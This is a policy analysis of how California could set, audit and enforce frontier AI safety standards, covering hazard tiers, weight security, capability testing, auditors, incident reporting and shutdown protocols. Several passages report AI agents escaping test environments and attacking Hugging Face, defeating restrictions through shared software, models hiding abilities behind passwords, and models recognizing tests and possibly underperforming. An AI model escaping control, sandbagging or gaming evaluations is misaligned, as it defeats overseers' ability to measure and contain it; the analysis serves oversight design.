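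*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which names no author, proposes a national tiered system. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. Government examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

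The plan borrows from two older systems. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread, which it judges largely by how much radioactive material they hold. Under its 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in Category 3, and 900 grams put it in the more hazardous Category 2. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's four biosafety levels work similarly for laboratories. Staff can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench at level 1, while work with Ebola requires level 4, where staff use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

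Companies already use tiers. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further precautions. The federal plan differs mainly in having the government set the levels. California could do the same. An invented scale for biological weapons might look like this:

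| Hazard level | What tests show | Security for weights | Extra duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model helps no more than a search engine | RAND level 2 | The company repeats its tests during training |
| B | It could help someone with a science degree make a known pathogen | RAND level 3 | An outside team repeats the tests |
| C | It could help a complete novice do so | RAND level 4 | No use outside the test team until the safeguards pass an attack test |

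Under this scale, a company could not call its model dangerous and then choose light precautions. It would also know in advance which protections a more capable model would need, and could start building them early. An early start matters because moving from level 3 to level 4 security may take longer than training the model.

The analogy is weakest on measurement, because an inspector can weigh plutonium but has no comparable way to measure how much a model would help a terrorist. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that reliable evaluation methods, measures for loss of control and certified assessors do not yet exist. The paper analyzes an OpenAI proposal from June 2026, but the same gaps would affect hazard levels. Six months is probably enough for agencies to agree on levels for biology, where companies already have thresholds to compare, but it looks very optimistic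 for loss of control.

The state could decide in advance that when tests are inconclusive, a model is placed at the higher level unless the company can rule that level out. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. The rule would give companies a reason to improve their tests, since better evidence could save them money. It would also mean that some harmless models get expensive protection.

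### Rewriting a promise to protect weights

Suppose a company's framework contains this invented but typical promise: "We protect model weights with security measures appropriate to the risk." An auditor could confirm only that the company has security measures and considers them appropriate.

A performance standard would replace "appropriate" with a result:

> A developer must protect the weights of a frontier model well enough to stop ten professional attackers with six months, $1 million and an ordinary employee's access. Each year, an independent team with these resources must try to remove a dummy file that has the same size and protections as the weights, and the developer fails if the team succeeds.

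The auditor would need the rules for the exercise, the attackers' logs, the company's security alerts from the same period and proof that the dummy file had the same protections as the weights. She should also choose the attackers and place the file herself. Otherwise the company could hire mediocre attackers, warn its staff or put the file on its best-protected server.

The trouble is that passing doesn't prove very much. If attackers like these would get through a company's defenses half the time, the company still has a 50% chance of passing. More generally, if each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of surviving *n* independent attacks is:

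(1 − *p*)^*n*

To be 95% confident that *p* is below 5%, a company would have to survive 59 attacks in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Each attack takes six months and costs up to $1 million, so this is impractical. A successful attack, however, is strong evidence of weak security and shows the company what to fix.

A prescriptive standard would list the precautions:

> A developer must register every copy of a frontier model's weights, encrypt stored copies, and have two authorized people approve each new copy. It must limit outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights so that removing a full copy would take at least 30 days.

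Each part of this standard calls for different evidence:

- For the register, the auditor scans the company's network for large files and compares what she finds with the list.
- For encryption, she takes a stored copy and checks that it is unreadable without the key.
- For approvals, she picks copies at random, asks for both approvals, and tries to make a copy with only one.
- For the traffic limit, she reads the network settings and tries to send out data faster than they allow.

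These checks take days rather than months, and two auditors should usually reach the same answer. The precautions are realistic, since Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was using both two-person approval and limits on outgoing traffic.

A precise rule such as the traffic limit can quickly go out of date. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so limiting outgoing data to about 0.77 megabytes per second would make stealing it take 30 days. But if a thief first compresses the weights to half a byte per parameter, which often does little damage to a model's abilities, the theft would take only seven and a half days under the same limit.

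The limit could also interfere with normal business. At about four bytes per token, 0.77 megabytes a second is roughly 190,000 tokens, which is plenty for a research team, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may need far more. The standard would need a separate channel for customers' answers, with software checking that nothing else leaves through it. Officials who didn't know how companies serve their models could easily miss this and write a rule that popular products would break.

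| | Original promise | Performance standard | Prescriptive standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is enough | The company | The state, by describing the attack | The state, by listing precautions |
| Main evidence | The company's own documents | Results of a realistic attack | Records, settings and spot checks |
| What a good result shows | The company has some security | One team failed to get in | The listed precautions are in place |
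| Easiest way to satisfy it on paper | Call any precaution appropriate | Arrange an easy test | Approve every request without reading it |

The last row matters most for two-person approval. If two managers approve 400 requests a month after spending a few seconds on each, the records will still look perfect. The auditor could check how long approvals take, or submit a few fake, unjustified requests and see whether anyone refuses them. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate. For basic security, this seems to be largely because outsiders lack access, since the checks themselves are well understood.

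To protect model weights, California would probably do best to start with a short list of required precautions and add a yearly attack test to find what the list misses. It could also let a company substitute another precaution that achieves the same objective, as the EU's Code does. The company should then have to prove that its substitute is as effective.

### Rewriting a promise to test for dangerous abilities

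Testing is harder to regulate than security because an auditor can't compare the test result with a known right answer. For example, a developer might promise, "We evaluate our models for dangerous capabilities as appropriate before release."

A performance standard could require a test that can detect whether a model doubles a novice's chance of completing the steps needed to make a pathogen, with harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with a search engine alone and 20% succeed with the model as well. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. Recruiting 400 novices and giving them weeks in a laboratory might take longer than the model stays on the market. Developers therefore rely on quicker tests, such as written questions about laboratory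 work, but nobody knows precisely how well the scores predict what a person could do in a laboratory.

The state could instead measure how good the testers are. An outside body could train a model to hide a particular ability, give it to the company's testing team along with several ordinary models, and require the team to find it. The team would have to give the auditor its answers before anyone revealed which model had the hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built similar models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Their models performed badly unless the prompt contained a password, but further training on a few good examples often brought out the hidden ability without the password. Passing would show that the team can find abilities hidden in this way, though a real model might hide them differently.

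A prescriptive standard would set out how to test:

> A developer must test a frontier model after every fourfold increase in training computation, before wide internal use, and before release. The developer must test a version without trained refusals, give that version suitable tools and at least 100 attempts at each task, and keep a record of every run.

The auditor would compare the test dates with the training logs, check which version the team used, and rerun a sample of tasks. She would also need a complete list of runs, including abandoned ones, because otherwise a company could run a test five times and report only the result it liked best.

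The number of attempts a model gets makes a big difference to its test results. If a model solves a hacking task on 2% of attempts, it has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A company that allowed 10 attempts would probably see its model fail and could honestly report that, but a criminal could keep trying. A vague duty to "evaluate" would let the company choose either number of attempts.

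Neither standard fully deals with models that can tell when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model would identify the test transcript about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it. A model that recognizes a test may behave more carefully or deliberately do badly, and its scores would then be a poor guide to what it does for customers.

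The EU's Code tells companies to minimize this kind of deception during tests, but an auditor can't easily check that they have succeeded. It would be more practical to require companies to build tests from real tasks, compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use, and retrain a copy of the model to perform as well as it can. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test, which is promising but too new to be the only method a regulation requires. For now, the state could require companies to report how often their models appeared to notice they were being tested, and to place less confidence in good results when that rate was high.

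### Keeping the standards useful

Once every new model answers nearly all of a test's questions correctly, the test can no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Questions can also leak into training data, which makes a model look more capable than it is. A regulation could give each test an expiry date, or retire it automatically once several models scored above 90%. The agency would need a replacement ready, so it would have to keep paying for new tests and keep some questions secret.

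The state would also have to choose a point of comparison. If it compared each new model with the latest rival models, each might pass because it added only a little danger, even as the total danger kept growing. Comparing models with a fixed year, like the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's framework, avoids this.

Companies will also learn what wording satisfies a standard. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework that any company may copy, based mainly on the EU's Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not consider the sample state of the art or believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels. The sample is useful to a small company that doesn't know where to start, but it also shows how a company could produce a respectable document without making its models much safer. A standard that requires test results, settings and logs is harder to satisfy this way than one that requires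 a description. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also argues for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith".

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have the government test its hazard levels against real incidents. California could test a draft standard the same way before adopting it, by asking whether a company could have met the draft and still had the incident. A draft that only required "isolated" test environments would fail this test when checked against the attack on Hugging Face. A better draft would also require the company to monitor all outgoing connections and hire people to try to escape from the environment.

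## How would the state check and enforce the standards?

GovOps wants licensed outside auditors to check whether developers meet the state's standards. It also wants the state to be able to order corrections and emergency shutdowns. California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed both laws on September 9, 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) adds a chapter on independent verification organizations (IVOs) to the state's Government Code. It requires the state to set up a process for deciding which outside organizations have the expertise to assess AI models, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The State of California's September executive order describes an IVO's job as reviewing models for safety risks and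 recommending ways to address them. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and officials then have four months to set out how organizations can apply.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. GovOps must set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only auditors in the registry may perform a "covered AI audit", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both laws define this audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

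This definition would probably include an audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework, because SB 53 requires the developer to do so. It might not include a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because no California law limits how much help a model may give. If the state adopted a baseline standard on biological weapons, the same test would become evidence of compliance, and only a registered auditor could perform it.

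Hiring an auditor remains voluntary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, noted that several bills had proposed mandatory AI audits but that California had enacted none of them. The July version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for practices well above the legal minimum, but a company would not have been liable just for missing one of those standards. By the time the bill passed, its title no longer mentioned a commission.

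### What GovOps would add

GovOps would make independent verification mandatory for large frontier developers. It calls for auditors to have full access and for reports to be unredacted. This would be a big change from SB 53, which gives outsiders no right to see what companies redact.

Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an evaluator under Anthropic's plan would see the full version of a developer's risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions and a judgment on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. The evaluator could criticize the company freely but could not disclose trade secrets. California could adopt the same arrangement, and the public would learn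 more from it than from a pass or fail.

GovOps also wants to license IVOs and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or technical expertise, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Revocation is a serious threat only if other IVOs can take over the work. If California had three IVOs and revoked one license, the other two might not have enough staff to examine every developer on time, so officials would be tempted to overlook an IVO's weaknesses.

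Another recommendation is to consider having state officials assign auditors, so that companies don't choose their own. GovOps would also add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud that would give more people access to computing power for AI.

The audit surcharge looks like a poor way to fund CalCompute. If five developers each spent $20 million a year on audits and the state added 10%, CalCompute would get $10 million a year, enough for perhaps a few hundred advanced AI chips. The surcharge would also raise the price of a thorough audit more than that of a quick one. A flat annual fee for each covered developer could raise the same amount without encouraging companies to buy less auditing.

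### What an audit can prove

The reliability of an auditor's conclusion depends on how much of the evidence she can check herself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels describe the audit rather than the safety of the model, so a dangerous model could receive a very reliable audit.

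| Level | What the auditor does | What she can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | A system appears to have certain properties, if the company's information is accurate | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The company's wider practices support its claims, though it could still be hiding something important | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
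| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims on trust | The same kind of conclusion with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Checks enough independently to detect any major deception | The company is not deceiving her about anything that matters to the result | No |

The difference between the first two levels would have mattered at OpenAI in July 2026. An AAL-1 audit might have accurately measured how well the company's research models could hack, but missed that its monitoring system did not cover the hacking tests. An AAL-2 auditor, who could read internal records and interview staff, would have had a better chance of noticing.

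Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. A California law could reasonably require AAL-2 for large frontier developers. It could not yet require an auditor to certify that a company has hidden nothing, because nobody knows how to do that. Brundage and several co-authors work for organizations that promote or conduct independent AI assessments, so they may benefit if audits become mandatory. Their recommendations therefore call for some caution, though they are frank about the limits of current methods.

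Audits also go out of date. If an auditor approves a model in March and the company trains it further and gives it new tools in April, her report no longer describes the current system. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report list the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. They also want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring between audits. This fits GovOps's plan for verification throughout a model's life better than an annual certificate would.

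### Gillian Hadfield's case for private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised GovOps, has long argued that licensed private companies should do more of the work of regulation. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system that would work roughly like this:

1. The government chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
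2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every covered company must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and can take away a regulator's license.

They argue that legislatures and public agencies often lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public. A private regulator, they say, could hire expensive engineers and change its methods quickly. It would also have a commercial reason to find cheaper ways of keeping models safe, because AI companies could switch to a competing regulator that achieved the same result at lower cost. Elected officials would still decide how much risk the public should accept.

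GovOps's plan relies less on the market than Hadfield and Clark's system, in which private regulators would write the detailed rules and enforce them. In GovOps's plan, the state would write the standards and IVOs would check compliance. The state would lose some of the inventiveness that Hadfield and Clark hope for, but developers could not seek out the private regulator with the easiest rules.

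The regulatory market also depends on the government being able to see which regulators are failing. That is feasible for car accidents, which are common enough to count. It is much harder for AI catastrophes. Suppose a careless regulator oversees two developers, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that neither causes one in five years is:

0.99^10 ≈ 90%

If an excellent regulator reduced the annual risk to 0.1%, the chance would be about 99%. Most of the time, the government would see the same perfect record from both and have no reason to revoke either license. It would need other evidence, such as near misses, or tests in which officials plant a known flaw and see whether the regulator finds it.

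### Auditors who need their clients

An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and there are very few frontier AI labs to audit. Khan counts roughly five. An auditor with two of them as clients could lose half its income by failing one.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, Lost Coast Outpost reported. Auditors need access as well as money, so paying them from a public fund would only partly relieve this pressure. A law that guaranteed them access would help more, because a lab could not punish a critical auditor by shutting it out.

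The history of financial auditing is a warning about companies paying their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after an accounting fraud that Andersen had failed to stop. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

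Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and to use standard contract terms, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient contract. Anyone moving between an auditor and a developer would first have to spend some time working for neither. GovOps's licensing plan could include all of these rules, but developers would still choose and pay their own auditors.

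The best evidence for having the state choose auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system on randomly selected factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

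The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would help without the central fund and the rechecks. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to recheck than an auditor's judgment about an AI model. Even so, the results favor GovOps's suggestion, and they suggest that California should pair it with public payment and spot checks.

### Having the government examine developers

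Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would have the government do the examining at first. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 proposal for federal law, ARI argues that a mandatory system could not rely on IVOs because no healthy market of them exists yet.

Government teams would test each company's models, and other examiners would study its safety practices. ARI compares these examiners to the Federal Reserve staff who permanently supervise the largest banks. Each method could catch problems that the other misses. Testing might show that a model had crossed a danger threshold without the company responding, and an inspection might show that the company had never run a required test.

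ARI distinguishes between checking whether a company follows its framework and deciding whether that framework meets the government's minimum standards. Private auditors could eventually help with the first, but only the government could do the second, because its decision would also influence the next set of standards.

Private auditors would enter in stages. At first, the government would conduct every examination. Once there were enough accredited IVOs for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, each developer would also have to hire one of its choice. In the final stage, two IVOs would examine each developer for each risk, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. The government would still perform some examinations to check the IVOs' work and to keep its own staff up to date.

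| | Existing California law | GovOps | Hadfield and Clark | ARI, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers undergo checks? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who sets the minimum? | Each company, through its framework | The state | The government sets outcomes and private regulators write rules | The federal government |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Possibly the state | The developer | The developer chooses one and the government another |

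ARI's plan deals better with dependence on clients, and the small number of developers makes it more practical. Khan, writing about a different federal plan, also thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five labs. Staffing would be difficult for California. ARI's plan would draw on federal experts and suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers. California would have to build a team that could understand unreleased models and persuade its members to turn down much higher salaries from the companies they inspect.

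California could combine approaches by licensing IVOs to do most of the testing and keeping a small state team to repeat some tests and decide whether a company has met the standards. This would cost much less than examining every developer directly, and the state would not have to rely entirely on auditors' findings.

### Reporting incidents within 48 hours

Some dangers will appear between audits, so GovOps also wants faster and wider incident reporting. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

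The shorter deadline would have made little difference in the case of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says that on July 20, 2026, its staff linked the company's agents to the attack. A 48-hour deadline would have fallen on July 22, a day after OpenAI told the public.

A wider definition of an incident would have mattered much more, because it could have required OpenAI to report the warning signs that one of its teams noticed in late May. The legislature would have to specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. Otherwise, a company could argue that it had not discovered an incident until its lawyers learned of it.

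With a very short deadline, staff may be writing about an incident when they should be containing it, and a company may know little after two days. The state could ask for a few basic facts within 48 hours and a full report later. It would also need people to read the reports. If several developers each reported as many losses of control as California alleges at OpenAI, those readers could miss an urgent report among minor ones.

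GovOps would also extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to Lost Coast Outpost. This would help the state check companies' reports, because outside testers are often contractors and sometimes see problems before managers do.

### Corrective orders and emergency shutdowns

After an audit or incident report revealed a problem, the state could issue a corrective order, which the company could contest before it took effect, or an emergency shutdown order, which would apply at once.

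A restaurant inspector makes the same distinction. She might give the owner two weeks to replace a faulty refrigerator and let him argue that it works, but she would close the kitchen immediately if sewage were running across the floor. A corrective order might give an AI developer 30 days to have monitoring in place for all internal tests. If the company thought one group of tests was harmless, it could argue that first.

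The right to object protects companies from mistaken orders, but a developer could keep using a model for months while it fought an order to improve the model's safeguards. The legislature could limit the delay by setting a deadline for deciding objections and letting officials impose temporary restrictions in the meantime.

Accounts differ on what would allow the state to order an emergency shutdown. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The Governor of California's press release describes the power more broadly, as authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Requiring a company to refuse first would keep officials from interfering while a competent company dealt with its own problem. But the law might then not cover a company that wanted to stop its agents and couldn't, or one that had not yet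 noticed they had escaped. OpenAI's failure in July was closer to these cases than to a refusal.

A better trigger would be a company's failure to contain the danger within a short time, whatever the reason. The state could then act against an incompetent company as well as a defiant one.

Shutting down a popular model could also be a mistake, because it might disrupt hospitals, software companies and millions of other users. An order limited to the dangerous activity would usually do less damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI had not released, so the state could have stopped those tests without interrupting ChatGPT.

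California could borrow the limits ARI proposes for similar federal orders. Only senior officials in offices named by the law could issue an order. It would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government asked, the order would stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the court took too long. To win an extension, the government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or about to happen. These limits seem sensible because they let officials act within minutes but not keep a model offline for months on a suspicion.

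### Making sure a shutdown works

An order to shut down a model is useless if the company can't carry it out. GovOps would therefore require large developers to have a risk containment protocol, meaning tested, layered ways to restrict or shut down a model. Developers would have to show that the protocol works before an emergency occurs.

The layers would let a company use the mildest step that solves the problem. It might first remove an agent's internet access, then suspend the account running it, then stop all use of the model, and finally cut power to the servers.

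Layers also protect against the failure of any one control. Suppose a model runs on 20,000 servers and a shutdown command works on each one 99.9% of the time. About 20 servers would keep running. If the company also cuts every server's network connection, and this works equally reliably, the average number still running and connected falls to 0.02, provided the two methods fail independently. Independence may be hard to achieve. OpenAI's agents, for example, defeated two restrictions through a single piece of shared software. An auditor should test each layer separately and also look for shared weaknesses like this one.

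A realistic drill would start without warning while many agents were working on long tasks. The auditor would measure how quickly each layer of the shutdown system worked and search for copies that were still running. She should also check that the people on duty have authority to act, so that a night engineer doesn't have to wait until morning for an executive's permission.

No protocol can shut down every copy of a model whose weights have left the company. Emergency shutdowns therefore depend on the security standards meant to prevent theft, and they offer very little protection against open-weight models after release.

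### Automated AI research

GovOps would have developers report quarterly on their use of AI to automate AI research, including how much computing power they devote to it. The state would also have a standby power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI research is fully automated. The concern is that models could improve faster than auditors or regulators can respond. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. ARI also proposes quarterly reports to the federal government, with any major change reported within four business days.

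The reports would be useful even if California never imposed a cap, because they could show that safety standards needed an early review. The cap would be much harder to apply. When an engineer uses an AI agent to write training software, some of the computing power goes to automating AI research, but a human is still involved. Unless the state defined what to count, companies could report very different numbers for the same work. A cap on computing power might also reward companies for making their automated research more efficient, and so fail to slow it down. And a limit in one state could push the work elsewhere, so the employees had good reason to ask for international coordination.

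### Who would enforce the standards?

GovOps has not specified which agency would be responsible for the standards or what the penalties would be. These are large gaps. A RAND study of how governments enforce security standards in high-risk industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care identified four essential parts of a working system: capable institutions with clear leadership, security requirements, checks on compliance, and ways to enforce the rules. GovOps has said a lot about requirements and checks, but much less about leadership and enforcement.

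Several existing state bodies could take part. GovOps will run the auditor registry, Cal OES already receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue. Dividing the work among them would use each one's experience, but it could also cause delays. If an auditor reported an escaped model on a Saturday night, she would need to know which office could order a shutdown, and that office would need someone on duty who understood her report.

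Penalties would have to be large to matter to these companies. Suppose skipping a required test lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $100 million, and the state has a 25% chance of catching the violation. The fine would have to exceed $400 million for the violation to lose money on average. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The state could raise the fine or improve its chance of finding violations. At a 50% chance, a fine above $200 million would be enough. The state could also order the company to withhold the model until the model passes the test. If officials found the violation before release, that order would take away the extra month of sales without a fine.

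## Should the state, the industry or each company set the minimum?

The state has the best claim to decide how much protection the public should get, because companies profit from releasing a model and other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. Companies know more about how to provide that protection, so the case against a state minimum is strongest where nobody yet knows what works, and much weaker for basic precautions such as monitoring. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body to set common standards, but no law would require developers to join it or follow its standards.

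### Competition and the careful developer

Suppose two rival labs are about to release similar models, and each could spend an extra month on safety tests. A lab that skips the tests while its rival runs them wins customers by releasing first. If both skip them, accidents put some customers off. The table gives invented profits for one of the labs:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
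| **Lab tests** | $500 million | $250 million |
| **Lab skips the tests** | $700 million | $450 million |

Whatever the rival does, the lab earns $200 million more by skipping. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and earn $450 million each, although each would earn $500 million if both tested. A mutual promise to test wouldn't help much, because each lab would gain by breaking it. A legal minimum would help if skipping the tests cost a lab more than $200 million in expected fines or lost sales.

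Anthropic's chief executive thinks competition can also improve companies' practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real" but describes an opposing "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts better staff and its rivals copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In the example, both labs would test without a law requiring it if a reputation for testing were worth more than $200 million.

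This probably works best for practices that recruits and customers can see. They can read a published safety report, but they can't easily tell whether a lab monitors its internal tests. Before July 2026, few people outside OpenAI could have known that its monitors did not cover the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's evidence is also limited to his own experience of recruiting for Anthropic. He doesn't treat the Race to the Top as sufficient, since he proposes legislation in the same essay.

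### Who pays for a catastrophe

Developers also have too little reason to prevent harm that they won't have to pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion could spend $20 million a year on a precaution that cuts the annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. The expected benefit to the public is:

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million a year

But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the precaution reduces its shareholders' expected loss by at most 0.0005 × $10 billion, or $5 million a year. That is less than the precaution costs them, even though the benefit to the public is well above the cost.

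An opponent of state standards could reply that victims can sue, and that a company that fears lawsuits will find the right precautions itself. This is more persuasive for the largest developers, which have much more than $10 billion to lose. But a company fears lawsuits less if it expects to win, and nobody knows how courts will treat escaped AI agents. In *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says both of the state's claims in its suit against OpenAI rest on "novel, untested legal arguments". Whatever the outcome, she thinks waiting for the damage is a losing strategy and wants rules for testing, incident reporting and outside audits.

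Governor-elect Xavier Becerra makes a simpler argument in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions to GovOps's report. He says AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety." That is a good reason to require outside auditors, but the auditors could still grade each company against its own framework, however weak. Becerra's argument justifies a state minimum only if it also means that companies should not choose the standard they are graded against.

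When he released the report, California Governor Gavin Newsom said that leaving regulation to companies lets "the fox guard the henhouse". He was attacking federal policy, and the charge would be exaggerated if applied to California, where SB 53 already makes large developers keep their published promises.

### The evidence dilemma

The main argument against acting now is that California may not know enough to write good rules. But harm could happen while the state waits. *Trust but Verify*, a guide to SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, describes this as the evidence dilemma.

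Bad rules can outlast the reasons for them. In the early 2000s, the federal standards agency NIST encouraged organizations to require complicated passwords and regular password changes. People responded with small, predictable changes, such as replacing a 1 with a 2, which made the new passwords easy to guess. NIST reversed its advice in 2017, but many organizations kept the old rule for years. A statute would have been harder to drop than this guidance. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly criticizes many AI bills for treating AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not fit future models.

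SB 53 was supposed to supply evidence for later rules, but so far it has produced little public evidence. The state has still learned a lot from other sources in the law's first 11 months. Agents have escaped from test environments at several companies, outside investigators have studied the worst attack, and OpenAI has described its own mistakes in detail. Ziosi and colleagues themselves expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve, which makes waiting riskier.

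Whether this is enough evidence depends on what the state wants to require. A useful check is to ask whether another year of disclosures could plausibly change the decision:

- **Monitoring agents during internal tests.** It is hard to imagine a report showing that a lab doesn't need to watch highly capable agents with access to tools.
- **Keeping a register of model weights.** A company can't protect copies it doesn't know about, and another year of data won't change that.
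- **Setting a danger threshold for loss of control.** New evidence could easily move the threshold, or show that the test behind it measures the wrong thing.

California could therefore make the first two binding standards and require only disclosure on the third. The dilemma is much harder if the legislature accepts or rejects "AI safety standards" as a single package.

Even a well-supported requirement can lock in a bad method. If the state required every company to monitor its models' written reasoning, as OpenAI does, the rule would become useless for a model that did most of its reasoning without writing it down. A better rule would let each company choose its monitoring method but require it to show that the method catches misbehavior planted by an auditor. The rule could also expire after two years unless the state renewed it, so officials would have to review new evidence.

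Several contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since taken jobs that give them or their employers a stake in California's choice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 state report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the guide's advisory group, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen, one of its writers, is at Cal OES. Ziosi and colleagues disclose all three moves. The moves are a reason to check the argument carefully, since it favors letting companies design their own precautions. But they are weak evidence of bias toward light regulation, because Anthropic now wants binding rules.

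### Expertise and the cost of compliance

A state agency could also write bad rules because it didn't understand the technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article by former federal AI officials and a digital policy specialist, warns that the people able to test frontier models increasingly work for private companies. It adds that no settled science exists for assessing them. The article is about a possible federal regulator, but a state would have at least as much trouble hiring.

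The lack of settled science is a problem for companies too. If nobody can measure how close a model is to helping a novice make a pathogen, the developer can't set a reliable threshold any better than the state can. The developer has better information about its own systems, but mandatory outside testing would give the state some of it. California could also borrow technical text from NIST or the European Union. It would still need some of its own experts, because officials who rely entirely on outside advice can't tell when it is wrong.

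Cost is a bigger concern for small companies than for large ones. If compliance cost $25 million a year, a developer with $25 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 5%. The large developer might welcome the rule because it would hurt its smaller rival more. Keeping SB 53's revenue test would spare the smallest companies.

If the legislature also counted research spending, some startups with little revenue would have to comply. A company with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on research could cover a $25 million compliance bill with 1.25% of its research budget, which would be a burden but probably wouldn't put it out of business. An independent lab with $200 million to spend would find the same bill much harder to pay, which is a good reason to give smaller developers fewer duties.

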